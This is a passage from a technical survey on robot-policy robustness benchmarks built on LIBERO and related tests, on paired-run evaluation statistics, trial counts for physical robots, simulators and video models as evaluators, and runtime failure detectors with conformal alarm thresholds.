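LIBERO, published in 2023, is a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, for instance by putting a can of alphabet soup in a basket. Most comparisons use 40 tasks in four groups of ten. Developers train a model further on demonstrations of these tasks, a step called fine-tuning, and then typically run each task 50 times. Many models now succeed in more than 95% of runs.

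*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this figure is inflated. A test run has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as the demonstrations. Only the starting positions of the objects differ, by amounts too small to see. In the notation of the first section, $D_{\text{use}}$ is almost the same as $D_{\text{design}}$, so the performance gap $G$ is close to zero even for a policy that has memorised one movement for each scene.

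Some models behaved as if they had done that. In a task with a bottle of salad dressing, Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of soup, and the arm picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm fetched the dressing as usual. These are single examples, but the team also moved objects by measured distances. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, an earlier model from the makers of π0.5, fell to zero when objects were moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and that of π0.5 fell to zero at about 0.4.

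### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models, among them OpenVLA, three versions of its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and UniVLA. They varied seven things separately. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, later ran the same test on π0.5 and five other recent models. The table gives success rates in percent:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | π0.5 |
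|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 96.5 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 70.6 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 75.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| Light | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 96.8 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 95.8 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| Layout of objects | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 86.5 |

In tests by Fei and colleagues, moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose by what they call modest amounts could cut a model's success rate from about 95% to below 30%. Both changes alter the relation between what the camera shows and how the arm has to move, which a lamp of a different colour does not. A wrist camera helps because it moves with the hand and sees the object up close, wherever the outside camera is. When the team blacked out the outside camera, three models with wrist cameras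 still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25 points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were hardly using the instruction, so they left it blank. OpenVLA-OFT then did about as well as before on one group of tasks and much worse only on the long ones. They also asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce where the demonstrations had always fetched alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually went for the original object. Because the scene predicted the task, the models had learned to choose the task from the scene, the same kind of shortcut as a policy that chooses it from the colour of the table.

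Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-Para* that rewording instructions lowered models' scores by 22 to 52 points. In 80% to 96% of the failures, the robot set off on a different path, as if it had mistaken one task for another, rather than fumbling the right one. This seems to contradict the finding that models ignore instructions. Both results would make sense if models need no instruction when the scene allows only one familiar task, but when it allows several, they respond correctly to the sentences they trained on and not always to paraphrases.

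### Do later models cope better?

Newer models do better on these tests. Averaged over the six changes other than wording, π0 scores 55% and π0.5 scores 85%. Different teams ran the two tests, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 30-point difference.

The standard LIBERO score does not show which models have improved. The scores of the six systems that Wang and colleagues tested spanned only 1.6 points on the original tasks, but 14.6 points on the six changes and 31.1 points on the paraphrases in *LIBERO-Para*. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the best original score, 98.1%, but succeeded in only 40.2% of runs with a moved camera. The team considers only three of its six test set-ups fully faithful to the official procedure, but the results from those three show the same pattern. Rankings also differ between the two tests of wording. Cosmos Policy came second of six on the *LIBERO-Plus* test and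 fifth on *LIBERO-Para*, so whether a model appears robust to language depends on which rewordings are used.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), released in October, is the broadest of these tests. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 changes applied before a run and 20 during one. Without changes, the policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of runs. Success rates fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% with changes made before the run, and to between 35.3% and 81.8% with changes made during it. MolmoAct2 did best with changes made before the run, falling from 97.2% to 71.2%. LingBot-VA did best with changes made during the run, falling from 98.5% to 81.8%.

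After a single change to how commands are executed, 15 of the 17 policies had a success rate of 5% or less. X-VLA reached 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%, so the tasks were still feasible and the other policies failed because they were brittle.

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, five policies each succeeded in at least 69% of runs under either of two changes alone, but in only 9% to 13% when both applied. If the two changes had caused failures independently, Cosmos Policy would still have succeeded in about 87% of runs. The paper presents the drop as evidence that a policy can be robust to each change alone but not to both together. However, the five policies are very different, and all fell to roughly the 12.5% they would score by succeeding at only one of the eight tasks. The combination may have made the other seven tasks impossible or nearly so, in which case the result is weak evidence about the policies.

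*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) applied 22 disturbances to seven models at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. The strength of a disturbance matters as much as its kind. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate under mild motion blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three strengths. Averages also hide peculiar weaknesses. Adding a distracting phrase to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate almost to zero, though the model tolerated other rewording fairly well.

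### A change in the middle of the task

In most of these tests the conditions are already different when the robot starts. In a kitchen, somebody may move the cup while the arm is reaching for it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, built 8,000 pairs of runs to measure what such an event does:

1. The policy performs a task without interference, and the program records its actions.
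2. The simulator starts again from the same state and replays exactly the same actions until the hand comes within about 18 centimetres of a chosen object.
3. One thing changes and stays changed, and the policy carries on from there.

There are eight kinds of event, with 1,000 pairs each. The target moves, its destination moves, the camera shifts, noise appears in the images, the lighting changes, surfaces change in appearance, extra objects appear, or an obstacle blocks the way. The researchers tested fourteen policies, some of them ordinary vision-language-action models and the others world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop.

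All fourteen did worse after an event, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The table shows six of them, with success rates in percent and losses in points:

| Policy | No event | Event | Objects moved | Camera or noise | Appearance and clutter | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3 | 66.9 | −26.6 | −19.3 | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| π0.5 | 79.7 | 65.7 | −24.2 | −23.1 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0 | 57.7 | −39.8 | −13.3 | −4.3 | −3.3 |
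| DiT4DiT | 65.1 | 39.4 | −26.6 | −49.7 | −16.2 | −4.5 |
| X-VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | −52.4 | −43.0 | −1.2 | −5.1 |
| SmolVLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | −21.2 | −16.6 | −3.3 | −2.7 |

Moving the target harmed eleven of the fourteen policies more than any other change did. World-action models, which learn to predict the scene, had no consistent advantage. HiMem-WAM lost 15.3 points and DiT4DiT lost 25.7. These policies also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't settle whether prediction helps in principle.

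### What pairing adds

Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes. For MolmoAct2, the best policy after an event, the counts were:

| | Success with the event | Failure with the event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the event | 5,091 | 1,336 | 6,427 |
| Failure without the event | 264 | 1,309 | 1,573 |
| Total | 5,355 | 2,645 | 8,000 |

The success rate was 80.3% (6,427 of 8,000 runs) without an event and 66.9% (5,355 of 8,000) with one. The 13.4-point drop is a net figure. The event caused 1,336 of the 6,427 runs that would otherwise have succeeded to fail, or 20.8%, but another 264 runs succeeded only with the event. This might happen, for example, if a target moved to where the arm was mistakenly heading. Counting the runs that changed in each direction requires comparing each run with and without the event, because two separate sets of runs would give only the totals.

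Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because both runs in a pair share the same easy or awkward starting position. If $b$ is the share of pairs in which the event turns success into failure and $c$ the share in which it does the opposite, the standard error of the difference over $N$ pairs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Here $b$ is 0.167 and $c$ is 0.033, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. With two independent sets of 8,000 runs, the margin would be about 1.3 points, and the researchers would need roughly twice as many runs to match the paired test's margin.

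A small drop in success rate can be misleading. SmolVLA lost the least, 11.0 points, but it succeeded only 26.1% of the time without the events, and the events turned 56.1% of those successes into failures. In one group of cases it succeeded only 0.4% of the time without the event, so no event could have lowered its success rate much. A weak policy may also never get close enough to the object to trigger the event, in which case both runs in the pair count as failures.

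### Is it the surprise or the new view?

A policy might fail after a camera shift because the shift interrupts it or because it can't work from the new viewpoint at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran the 1,000 camera cases a third time, with the camera in its new place from the start:

| Policy | Old view throughout | New view from the start | View changes mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
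| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

The new view caused most of the drop in performance. All three policies did better when they started in the familiar view, probably because they were already close to the object when the view changed. HiMem-WAM's 68.8% success rate shows that the tasks were feasible from the new camera position. X-VLA's success rate fell by 66.9 points. Even if a perfect controller could complete every task from the old view, greater difficulty would explain at most 31.2 of those points (100 minus 68.8), so at least 35.7 are due to brittleness.

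But changing the view mid-run also causes some failures. Across the three policies, 84 runs succeeded with either view fixed throughout and failed only when the view changed halfway.

Action chunks delay a policy's reaction to any change, but observing more often did not remove the drop in success caused by events. The team varied the number of actions between observations from 2 to 16 on a fixed set of 800 pairs. In all 18 combinations of policy and interval, success with an event was 11.1 to 23.0 points lower than without one. With an event, X-VLA's success rate was 10.8% when it observed after every 2 actions and 39.2% when it observed after every 16. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also found no consistent benefit from cutting chunks short. Average success under five mid-task changes was 21.6% when policies completed each chunk, 24.1% when they stopped halfway and 19.2% when they stopped after an eighth.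 A new image helps little if the policy can't respond to it correctly, and each extra decision is another chance for error.

A program that repaired damaged images before X-VLA received them helped more, but image damage is the only fault it can address. In 300 runs with sudden noise, the program raised X-VLA's success rate from 40.7% to 47.7%.

### How many trials does a physical robot need?

A simulator can run 16,000 attempts for one policy, but with a physical robot, a person has to put the objects back after every attempt. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task.

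Suppose a robot succeeds in 12 of 15 trials, or 80%. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $n$ the number of trials, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

which here comes to 80% plus or minus 20 points. The formula is rough for so few trials, and a more exact method puts the true rate between 55% and 93%. Now somebody moves the camera and the robot succeeds in 9 of 15. The observed drop is 20 points, but the margin on a difference between two such small samples is about 32 points, so the test can't distinguish a serious weakness from bad luck.

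Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of trials for a chosen margin when the success rate is about 80%:

| Margin | Trials per condition | Time at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| ±20 points | 16 | 16 minutes |
| ±10 points | 62 | about 1 hour |
| ±5 points | 246 | about 4 hours |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | about 26 hours |

Measuring a policy's success rate to within 5 percentage points under the original conditions and seven kinds of change would take 1,968 trials, or about 33 hours of resetting the table. This covers one task and one strength of each change. Testing every combination of six factors with five values each would take 15,625 trials, even with only one trial per combination.

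Testers therefore have to choose which factors to vary. It makes sense to start with those that will vary where the robot is going to work and those that hurt performance in simulation. Liao and colleagues chose the object's position, the height of the table and the position of the external camera. They fine-tuned π0 on three tasks for a real arm, using demonstrations that covered only part of the range they planned to test. For instance, the demonstrations had the table 1 or 3 inches above a reference level, and the tests also included 2 inches. They then tested all 2,331 arrangements the arm could reach.

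Performance was most sensitive to the object's position, somewhat less to the camera's position and least to the table's height. Such rankings depend on how far the experimenter moves each item. Here, the new object positions were about 6 inches from the familiar ones, the camera position about 2.5 feet and the table height 1 inch. Changing two factors at once reduced performance by about the sum of the two separate losses, unlike in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, where performance collapsed suddenly.

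### Letting a program choose the next trial

Neighbouring set-ups usually give similar results. If the robot grasps a block in two places, it will probably grasp it halfway between them, and a trial there is largely wasted. Liao and colleagues used this to save work:

1. A person runs 30 trials in randomly chosen set-ups and scores each by how far the robot got, for example from 0 for no useful movement to 6 for a block in the pot.
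2. A statistical model learns from these scores to predict the result of every untested set-up, and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. The program picks the set-up whose result should teach the model most. The person runs it, and the model updates.

The team had already run every set-up, so it could replay this procedure on the recorded results and check the predictions. With a budget of 100 trials, active selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random selection to match random selection's best accuracy. Random selection was still a strong competitor, and active selection might save more trials with more than three factors.

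The program chooses informative set-ups, which may be unusually hard, so the experimenter has to estimate the robot's success rate by averaging the model's predictions over all set-ups rather than the results of the chosen trials. If performance changes abruptly, as when an object just leaves the camera's view, a model that assumes smooth changes may miss it.

### Simulators and video models as test tracks

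A better simulator could replace many of these trials if its results match those from real robots. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulator that the company adjusted until the simulated arms stayed within millimetres of the real ones when following recorded commands. For a model trained only on real data, scores in the simulator and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.84. The best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of runs under conditions like those in the training data and in 34.3% under new ones.

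Building such a simulator takes a lot of work because engineers have to model every object. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) replaces it with a model that generates video. The model, Veo 2, had learned from a huge collection of ordinary videos, and the researchers fine-tuned it on recordings of robots. It takes the current camera images and the planned movements and generates what the robot's four cameras would show next. The policy plans its next movements from the generated images, and the loop repeats for 8 seconds. To test a change, the researchers use an image-editing program to alter the first picture, for example by adding a red cloth to the table, so they don't have to change a real scene.

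The team compared the video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model accurately ranked eight versions of a policy in familiar scenes. For the strongest version, it also predicted that soft toys lying about would do little harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. This matched the real trials, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates, though that figure comes from only a handful of conditions.

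The predicted success rates were consistently too low. The ranking of policies can still be correct if the predictions are too low by about the same amount for every policy, but a company that needs to know whether its robot succeeds nine times in ten can't rely on the predicted rates. Objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated scenes, and contact with small objects was unreliable. The changes the team checked mostly affected what the robot saw, so the agreement is little evidence that a video model could predict the effect of a heavier or more slippery cup.

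Video allows tests that would be dangerous to run on a real robot. When told to close a laptop, a simulated robot shut it on a pair of scissors. The researchers used props to reproduce the behaviour on the real robot.

### Are the tests unfair?

One objection to these tests is that the changes are artificial. A kitchen robot's camera rarely jumps sideways in the middle of a task, and the test designers choose how far it moves. Results differ between tests for this reason. An obstacle lowered π0.5's score by only 4.2 points in *LIBERO-MAX*, but in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* π0.5 succeeded in only 19.8% of runs with a blocked path. Both tests also give each kind of change a fixed weight, whereas in a home the light changes every day and the camera perhaps once a year. Their averages therefore don't predict how often a robot will fail at work.

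However, the weaknesses seem real. The physical arm in Liao and colleagues' experiment was also sensitive to object position and camera angle, and crashes knocked the camera on the racing drone MonoRace out of alignment. Even a quarter of the original camera shift, applied mid-task, cut X-VLA's success rate from 68.2% to 51.7%. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues trained models against the most damaging disturbances they could find. This raised π0's success rate on disturbed LIBERO tasks by 12.6 points. Their method also helped on a real arm, which it would not have done if the weaknesses were purely artificial. Under four types of disturbance, it beat π0 by 65.6 points when both had only 25 demonstrations, and by 30 points when demonstrations were plentiful.

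The more serious objection is that a model may lose the broad abilities it started with when its developers fine-tune it on a few dozen nearly identical scenes. The tests would then reflect the LIBERO data rather than the model. Two results support this view. After training in 104 locations, π0.5 performed almost as well in unfamiliar homes as in familiar ones. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, researchers trained π0.5 further on eight tasks under changed conditions, with ten demonstrations per task, and its average success on other tasks under five kinds of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%.

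Training on more recordings of the same movements made little difference for OpenVLA-OFT. One version was trained on more than 20,000 recordings from *LIBERO-Plus*, which show the original LIBERO movements under altered conditions. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, it averaged 59.2% on changes made before the run, compared with 58.9% for the ordinary version.

In *LIBERO-X*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection by collecting a more varied set of 2,520 demonstrations, covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes. Each scene had about six tasks, so a model could not infer the task from the scene. They fine-tuned five models on these data, then tested them while adding one kind of change after another. π0.5 succeeded in 65.2% of runs when objects had moved only slightly. Its success rate fell to 53.2% with larger shifts, 36.0% when objects swapped places, 24.1% with unfamiliar or confusingly similar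 objects, and 18.0% when the instructions were also reworded.

Variety alone evidently did not make the models robust. But the data contained only about four demonstrations per task, which may be why even the best model failed a third of the easiest tests. Some of the later levels are also harder for any controller. The OpenVLA-OFT version trained on *LIBERO-Plus* recordings scored below 1% at every level, while one trained on the new demonstrations reached 29.0% at the first. The team credits the variety of the movements, but the second version had also trained on data made for this test, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of its advantage came from variety.

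Google DeepMind tested policies trained on demonstrations that a fleet of real robots had collected over a year, so a small dataset is unlikely to explain their mistakes. The policies performed well with toys scattered on the table. But when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the strongest policy reached for a banana, an object from its training data.

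## Detecting trouble during operation and adapting on the spot, 2018 to 2026

No training set covers everything, so a robot will eventually face a situation for which it has learned no good response. It could stop or call for help if it detected this in time, but learned policies usually fail to detect it, which was also McCarthy's main complaint about expert systems. Researchers have therefore built separate detectors that run alongside a policy and raise an alarm when it seems likely to fail.

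### Why a policy's confidence is a poor guide

Policies such as OpenVLA choose each part of a movement from a fixed list of options and give every option a probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the list has no option for an unfamiliar situation. Training determines these probabilities only for situations like the recorded ones, so a policy that has learned to reach for a mug to the left of a red mat may still give that movement a high probability after somebody has moved the mug. Low confidence can also be harmless. If half the demonstrators picked up the left cup first and half the right, a good policy gives each option about 50%.

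*SAFE* (2025) measured how well such probabilities separate failed runs from successful ones. Its score is the percent chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning value than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. On simulated tasks that the detectors had not trained on, four measures based on the policy's own probabilities scored 50 to 54 for OpenVLA and 58 to 69 for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that also chooses from a list. Small networks trained on the policy's internal numbers from successes and failures in other tasks scored 72 to 73 for OpenVLA and 80 to 84 for π0-FAST. The internal numbers evidently contain information about failure that is missing from the output probabilities.

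### Four warning signals

A detector can measure how far the current observation is from those in successful runs. It usually compares the policy's internal description of each image, because a harmless shadow can change thousands of pixels. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, used random network distillation, a method from 2018 that originally rewarded game-playing agents for exploring. One network, $g$, has random weights that never change. A second, $f$, learns to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on observations from successful runs. The novelty score is

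$$s(o_t) = \|f(o_t) - g(o_t)\|.$$

The second network has learned to match the first only where it had training data, so the difference between them tends to be larger when the observation is unfamiliar.

Disagreement is another signal. Many policies build their motions from random numbers, so a detector can have the policy produce several plans for the same image and compare them. But a wide spread doesn't always mean trouble. Suppose 16 of 32 plans pass a vase 10 centimetres to the left and 16 pass it 10 centimetres to the right. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, although both routes are fine. If the plans were scattered evenly over 16 neighbouring centimetres, the standard deviation would be only 4.6 centimetres, although the policy has no clear plan. Römer and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells and compute the entropy,

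$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of plans in cell $c$. With cells 1 centimetre wide, the entropy is 1 bit for the two clear routes and 4 bits for the scattered plans.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a detector, first published in 2024, that looks for erratic motion by comparing a policy's plans over time. Each new action chunk overlaps the previous one, so the policy plans most moments more than once. If it switches back and forth between passing a vase on the left and on the right, the robot may hit the vase. The detector measures the statistical distance between successive sets of plans over the period they share and adds these distances into a running score. However, plans also change abruptly when a policy settles on one of several good options. In three simulated tasks where this was common, Römer and colleagues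 found that Agia's score caught fewer than half of the failures. Sampling many plans is also slow on a large model. *SAFE* reports that producing ten plans took π0 about one and a half times as long as producing one, and π0-FAST more than twice as long.

A robot that steadily puts a cup in the wrong cupboard may trigger none of these alarms. Agia therefore added a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words. It uses the task description, the time limit and the video so far to judge whether the robot is making progress. The model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer. The video was necessary, because with only a single image the model flagged every successful run of a simulated box-closing task. In simulated tests where robots mostly failed in this steady way, the score for erratic motion caught 44% of failures on its own and 93% together with a vision-language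 model.

### Unusual scenes that cause no failure

Detectors that measure how far a scene is from familiar images can raise an alarm even when the robot can still do its task. In Agia's box-closing task, the policy succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, but three such detectors flagged every one of those successes. A household robot with such a detector could stop setting the table just because the tablecloth is new.

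*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of physical robots succeeding in unfamiliar conditions. One policy sometimes folded a towel that started out crumpled with a blue spatula beside it, although neither the crumpling nor the spatula had appeared in training. Another policy, trained only with white and grey towels, could wipe up a spill with a green one.

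Some faults appear only after the robot starts moving. Römer and colleagues had a robot arm fold a rope into a pretzel, and in some runs they first twisted the rope about its own axis. The first image looked normal, so no detector could have found the fault from the starting scene. But the twisted rope bent differently and sprang back when the arm put it down.

Their detector raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the plans are scattered. Over five tasks, two of them on physical robots, this rule caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Raising an alarm when either condition was met caught nearly all failures, but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs.

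### Setting the alarm threshold

Somebody has to decide how high a score may go before the alarm sounds. Collecting failures on purpose would be dangerous for some robots, so detectors such as the one in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) set the threshold from successful runs. Conformal calibration is a way to do this with a known false-alarm rate:

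1. Run the policy under the intended conditions and keep $M$ successful runs.
2. Record the highest score the detector reached in each run.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest, and use number $k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$ as the threshold. Here $\delta$ is the acceptable false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 50 runs and a target of 5%, $51 \times 0.95$ is 48.45, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. If the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

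This works for any kind of score, but the probability is an average over possible calibration sets. Someone who happens to record 50 unusually smooth runs will set the threshold too low. About 28% of sets of 50 would give an actual false-alarm rate above 5%. A strict target also requires a minimum number of runs, which is 19 for a 5% target. With only ten runs, the formula would set the threshold at the 11th smallest score, which doesn't exist.

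The calculation uses no data from failed runs, so it guarantees nothing about how many failures the detector will catch. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the same false-alarm target but catch only about 4% of failures. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would also require data from failed runs.

The false-alarm rate doesn't carry over to new conditions either. If evening light raises the scores enough that 15 of 50 successful runs exceed the old threshold, the rate is 30%. Römer and colleagues missed their target rate in tests that included changed conditions, and they attribute the miss to the change. They had also trained the novelty detector on the same runs they used to set the threshold. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training data than on new data, so reusing those runs tends to make the threshold too low.

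Scores also vary during a run and are often lowest at the start. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes over time, set at the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. A moderately high score can therefore set off the alarm early in a run.

### Detection on physical robots

In Agia's physical test, a wheeled robot with an arm had to push a chair under a table. Römer and colleagues used recordings of the same task, as well as their pretzel task:

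| Task and detector | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair: erratic motion (Agia) | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Chair: vision-language model (Agia) | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Chair: either of these (Agia) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 s |
| Chair: novelty and scattered plans (Römer and colleagues) | 100% | 93% | 27% of time limit |
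| Pretzel: novelty and scattered plans (Römer and colleagues) | 100% | 70% | 33% of time limit |

These tests are small, so a detector that catches ten failures out of ten could have a true detection rate as low as 69%. Römer and colleagues also chose the threshold type and other settings that worked best on their test tasks, and the threshold they chose has no conformal guarantee. Averaged over their five tasks, it caught 91% of failures, while a conformal threshold caught 72%. The conformal threshold left more successful runs without an alarm (84%, compared with 65%), but its alarms came later, almost halfway through the time limit rather than less than a third of the way through.

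Some alarms come too late to prevent the failure. Agia says the combined detector is meant to detect failures as they happen, not predict them. In two of the real-arm examples in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, measured how distribution shift affects the detector from *SAFE*. They trained and calibrated it on runs of a real arm controlled by π0 in familiar conditions, then tested it with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged 0.41 over nine threshold settings. Adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised the average to 0.54.

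An alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs that were correctly left alone. A detector with a low F1 score can therefore still be useful, but these results are far from reliable. With π0-FAST, the added runs raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 of a constant alarm. The added runs help only if they resemble the changes the robot later meets, and they don't restore the conformal guarantee.

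Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the robot rarely fails. Suppose a detector catches every failure and also flags 10% of successful runs, roughly as in the chair test. Then 91% of its alarms are correct if half of all runs fail, but only 9% are correct if one run in 100 fails. Tests with equal numbers of successes and failures therefore make alarms look more reliable than they would be on a household robot that rarely fails.

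### What to do after an alarm

Whether false alarms matter depends on how bad an interruption is compared with a failure. If a failure is as bad as 20 interruptions, and interrupting prevents it, the robot should interrupt its work whenever the chance of failure is above 5%. Even alarms that are right only 9% of the time would then be worth acting on. Römer and colleagues similarly note that an early warning may justify more false alarms in surgery, whereas in a warehouse a misplaced parcel is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm.

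The simplest response is to stop. This is safe for an arm above an empty table, but a drone that stops its rotors falls, and a humanoid that freezes mid-stride may topple. A car that stops in a fast lane can cause a collision. An arm that holds still while pouring hot water keeps pouring, and one that cuts power to its motors may drop the kettle. Stopping is safe only if the robot can stay in its current place and position without making things worse.

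Otherwise the robot needs a backup controller, usually a simpler program that does something modest, such as landing, putting an object down or pulling over. The alarm has to come while the robot can still do this. At 1 metre a second, a robot travels 14 metres in the 14 seconds a vision-language model takes to respond, which is why Agia relies on the faster detector for erratic motion. The backup should also not depend on whatever has gone wrong. When Stanley's camera program found no clear road, for example, the vehicle fell back on its lasers. A second program using the same camera might have failed for the same reason.

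A robot can also ask a person for help, as robotaxis do, or back up and try again. Asking works only if the robot can wait safely and someone is free to answer. The detector studies mainly measure the alarms, so there is much less evidence on how often these responses prevent harm.

### Learning from failed attempts

Some policies adjust to a slippery floor or a heavy load within a run, as the walking robots trained in simulation did. If a policy has never learned a suitable response, its makers can retrain it on its own attempts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, did this in September 2026 with π0.5 on a real arm:

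1. The robot makes 50 attempts, each of which counts only as a success or a failure.
2. A second network learns to estimate, from recent images, the probability $\hat p_t$ that an attempt will succeed. At the end of an attempt, its training target is 1 or 0. At every earlier moment, the target is the estimate for the next moment, so information about the result gradually spreads back to the earlier steps.
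3. Reinforcement learning updates the policy with $\hat p_t - 1$ as the reward. This is never positive, so the policy gains nothing by dawdling.
4. The new policy makes another 50 attempts, and both networks train again.

The estimates let the policy learn from the good parts of a failed attempt. If the robot grasps a bowl properly and then tips it over, the estimated probability of success can rise at the grasp and fall later.

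In one task, the arm had to place a shuttlecock on top of another one on a plate. In the other, it had to take a carrot from a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. The team tested the policy before and after the 100 practice attempts:

| Test conditions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttlecock, familiar | 21 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Shuttlecock, new colour | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shuttlecock, moved | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
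| Shuttlecock, total | 30 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Carrot, familiar | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Carrot, farther away or turned | 8 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Carrot, total | 32 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

More than half of the shuttlecock gain came from positions the demonstrations had not covered, where the policy had always failed. The paper doesn't specify whether the robot practised in those positions. It may have learned only situations it had practised, or practice in familiar positions may have carried over to new ones, which would be much more useful. The gains were also uneven. With the carrot at one of the new angles, the robot still succeeded in only one of four attempts.

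The team also trained a version whose success estimator learned once from all 100 attempts instead of being updated between rounds. It scored 39 of 50 with the shuttlecock and 36 of 50 with the carrot. These scores differ from those of the updated version by four and six successes, which could be due to chance, so most of the demonstrated benefit comes from practice, not from updating the estimator.

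Rajaprakash and colleagues propose, but have not tested, linking alarms to retraining. When the alarm sounds, a person would take over, and the corrections would be added to the training data for both the policy and the detector. This resembles DAgger, except that the expert steps in only when the detector raises an alarm, so a missed failure produces no correction. Retraining also makes the alarm threshold out of date, because it was calibrated on runs from the old policy. Someone has to record new successful runs before the 5% target applies again.
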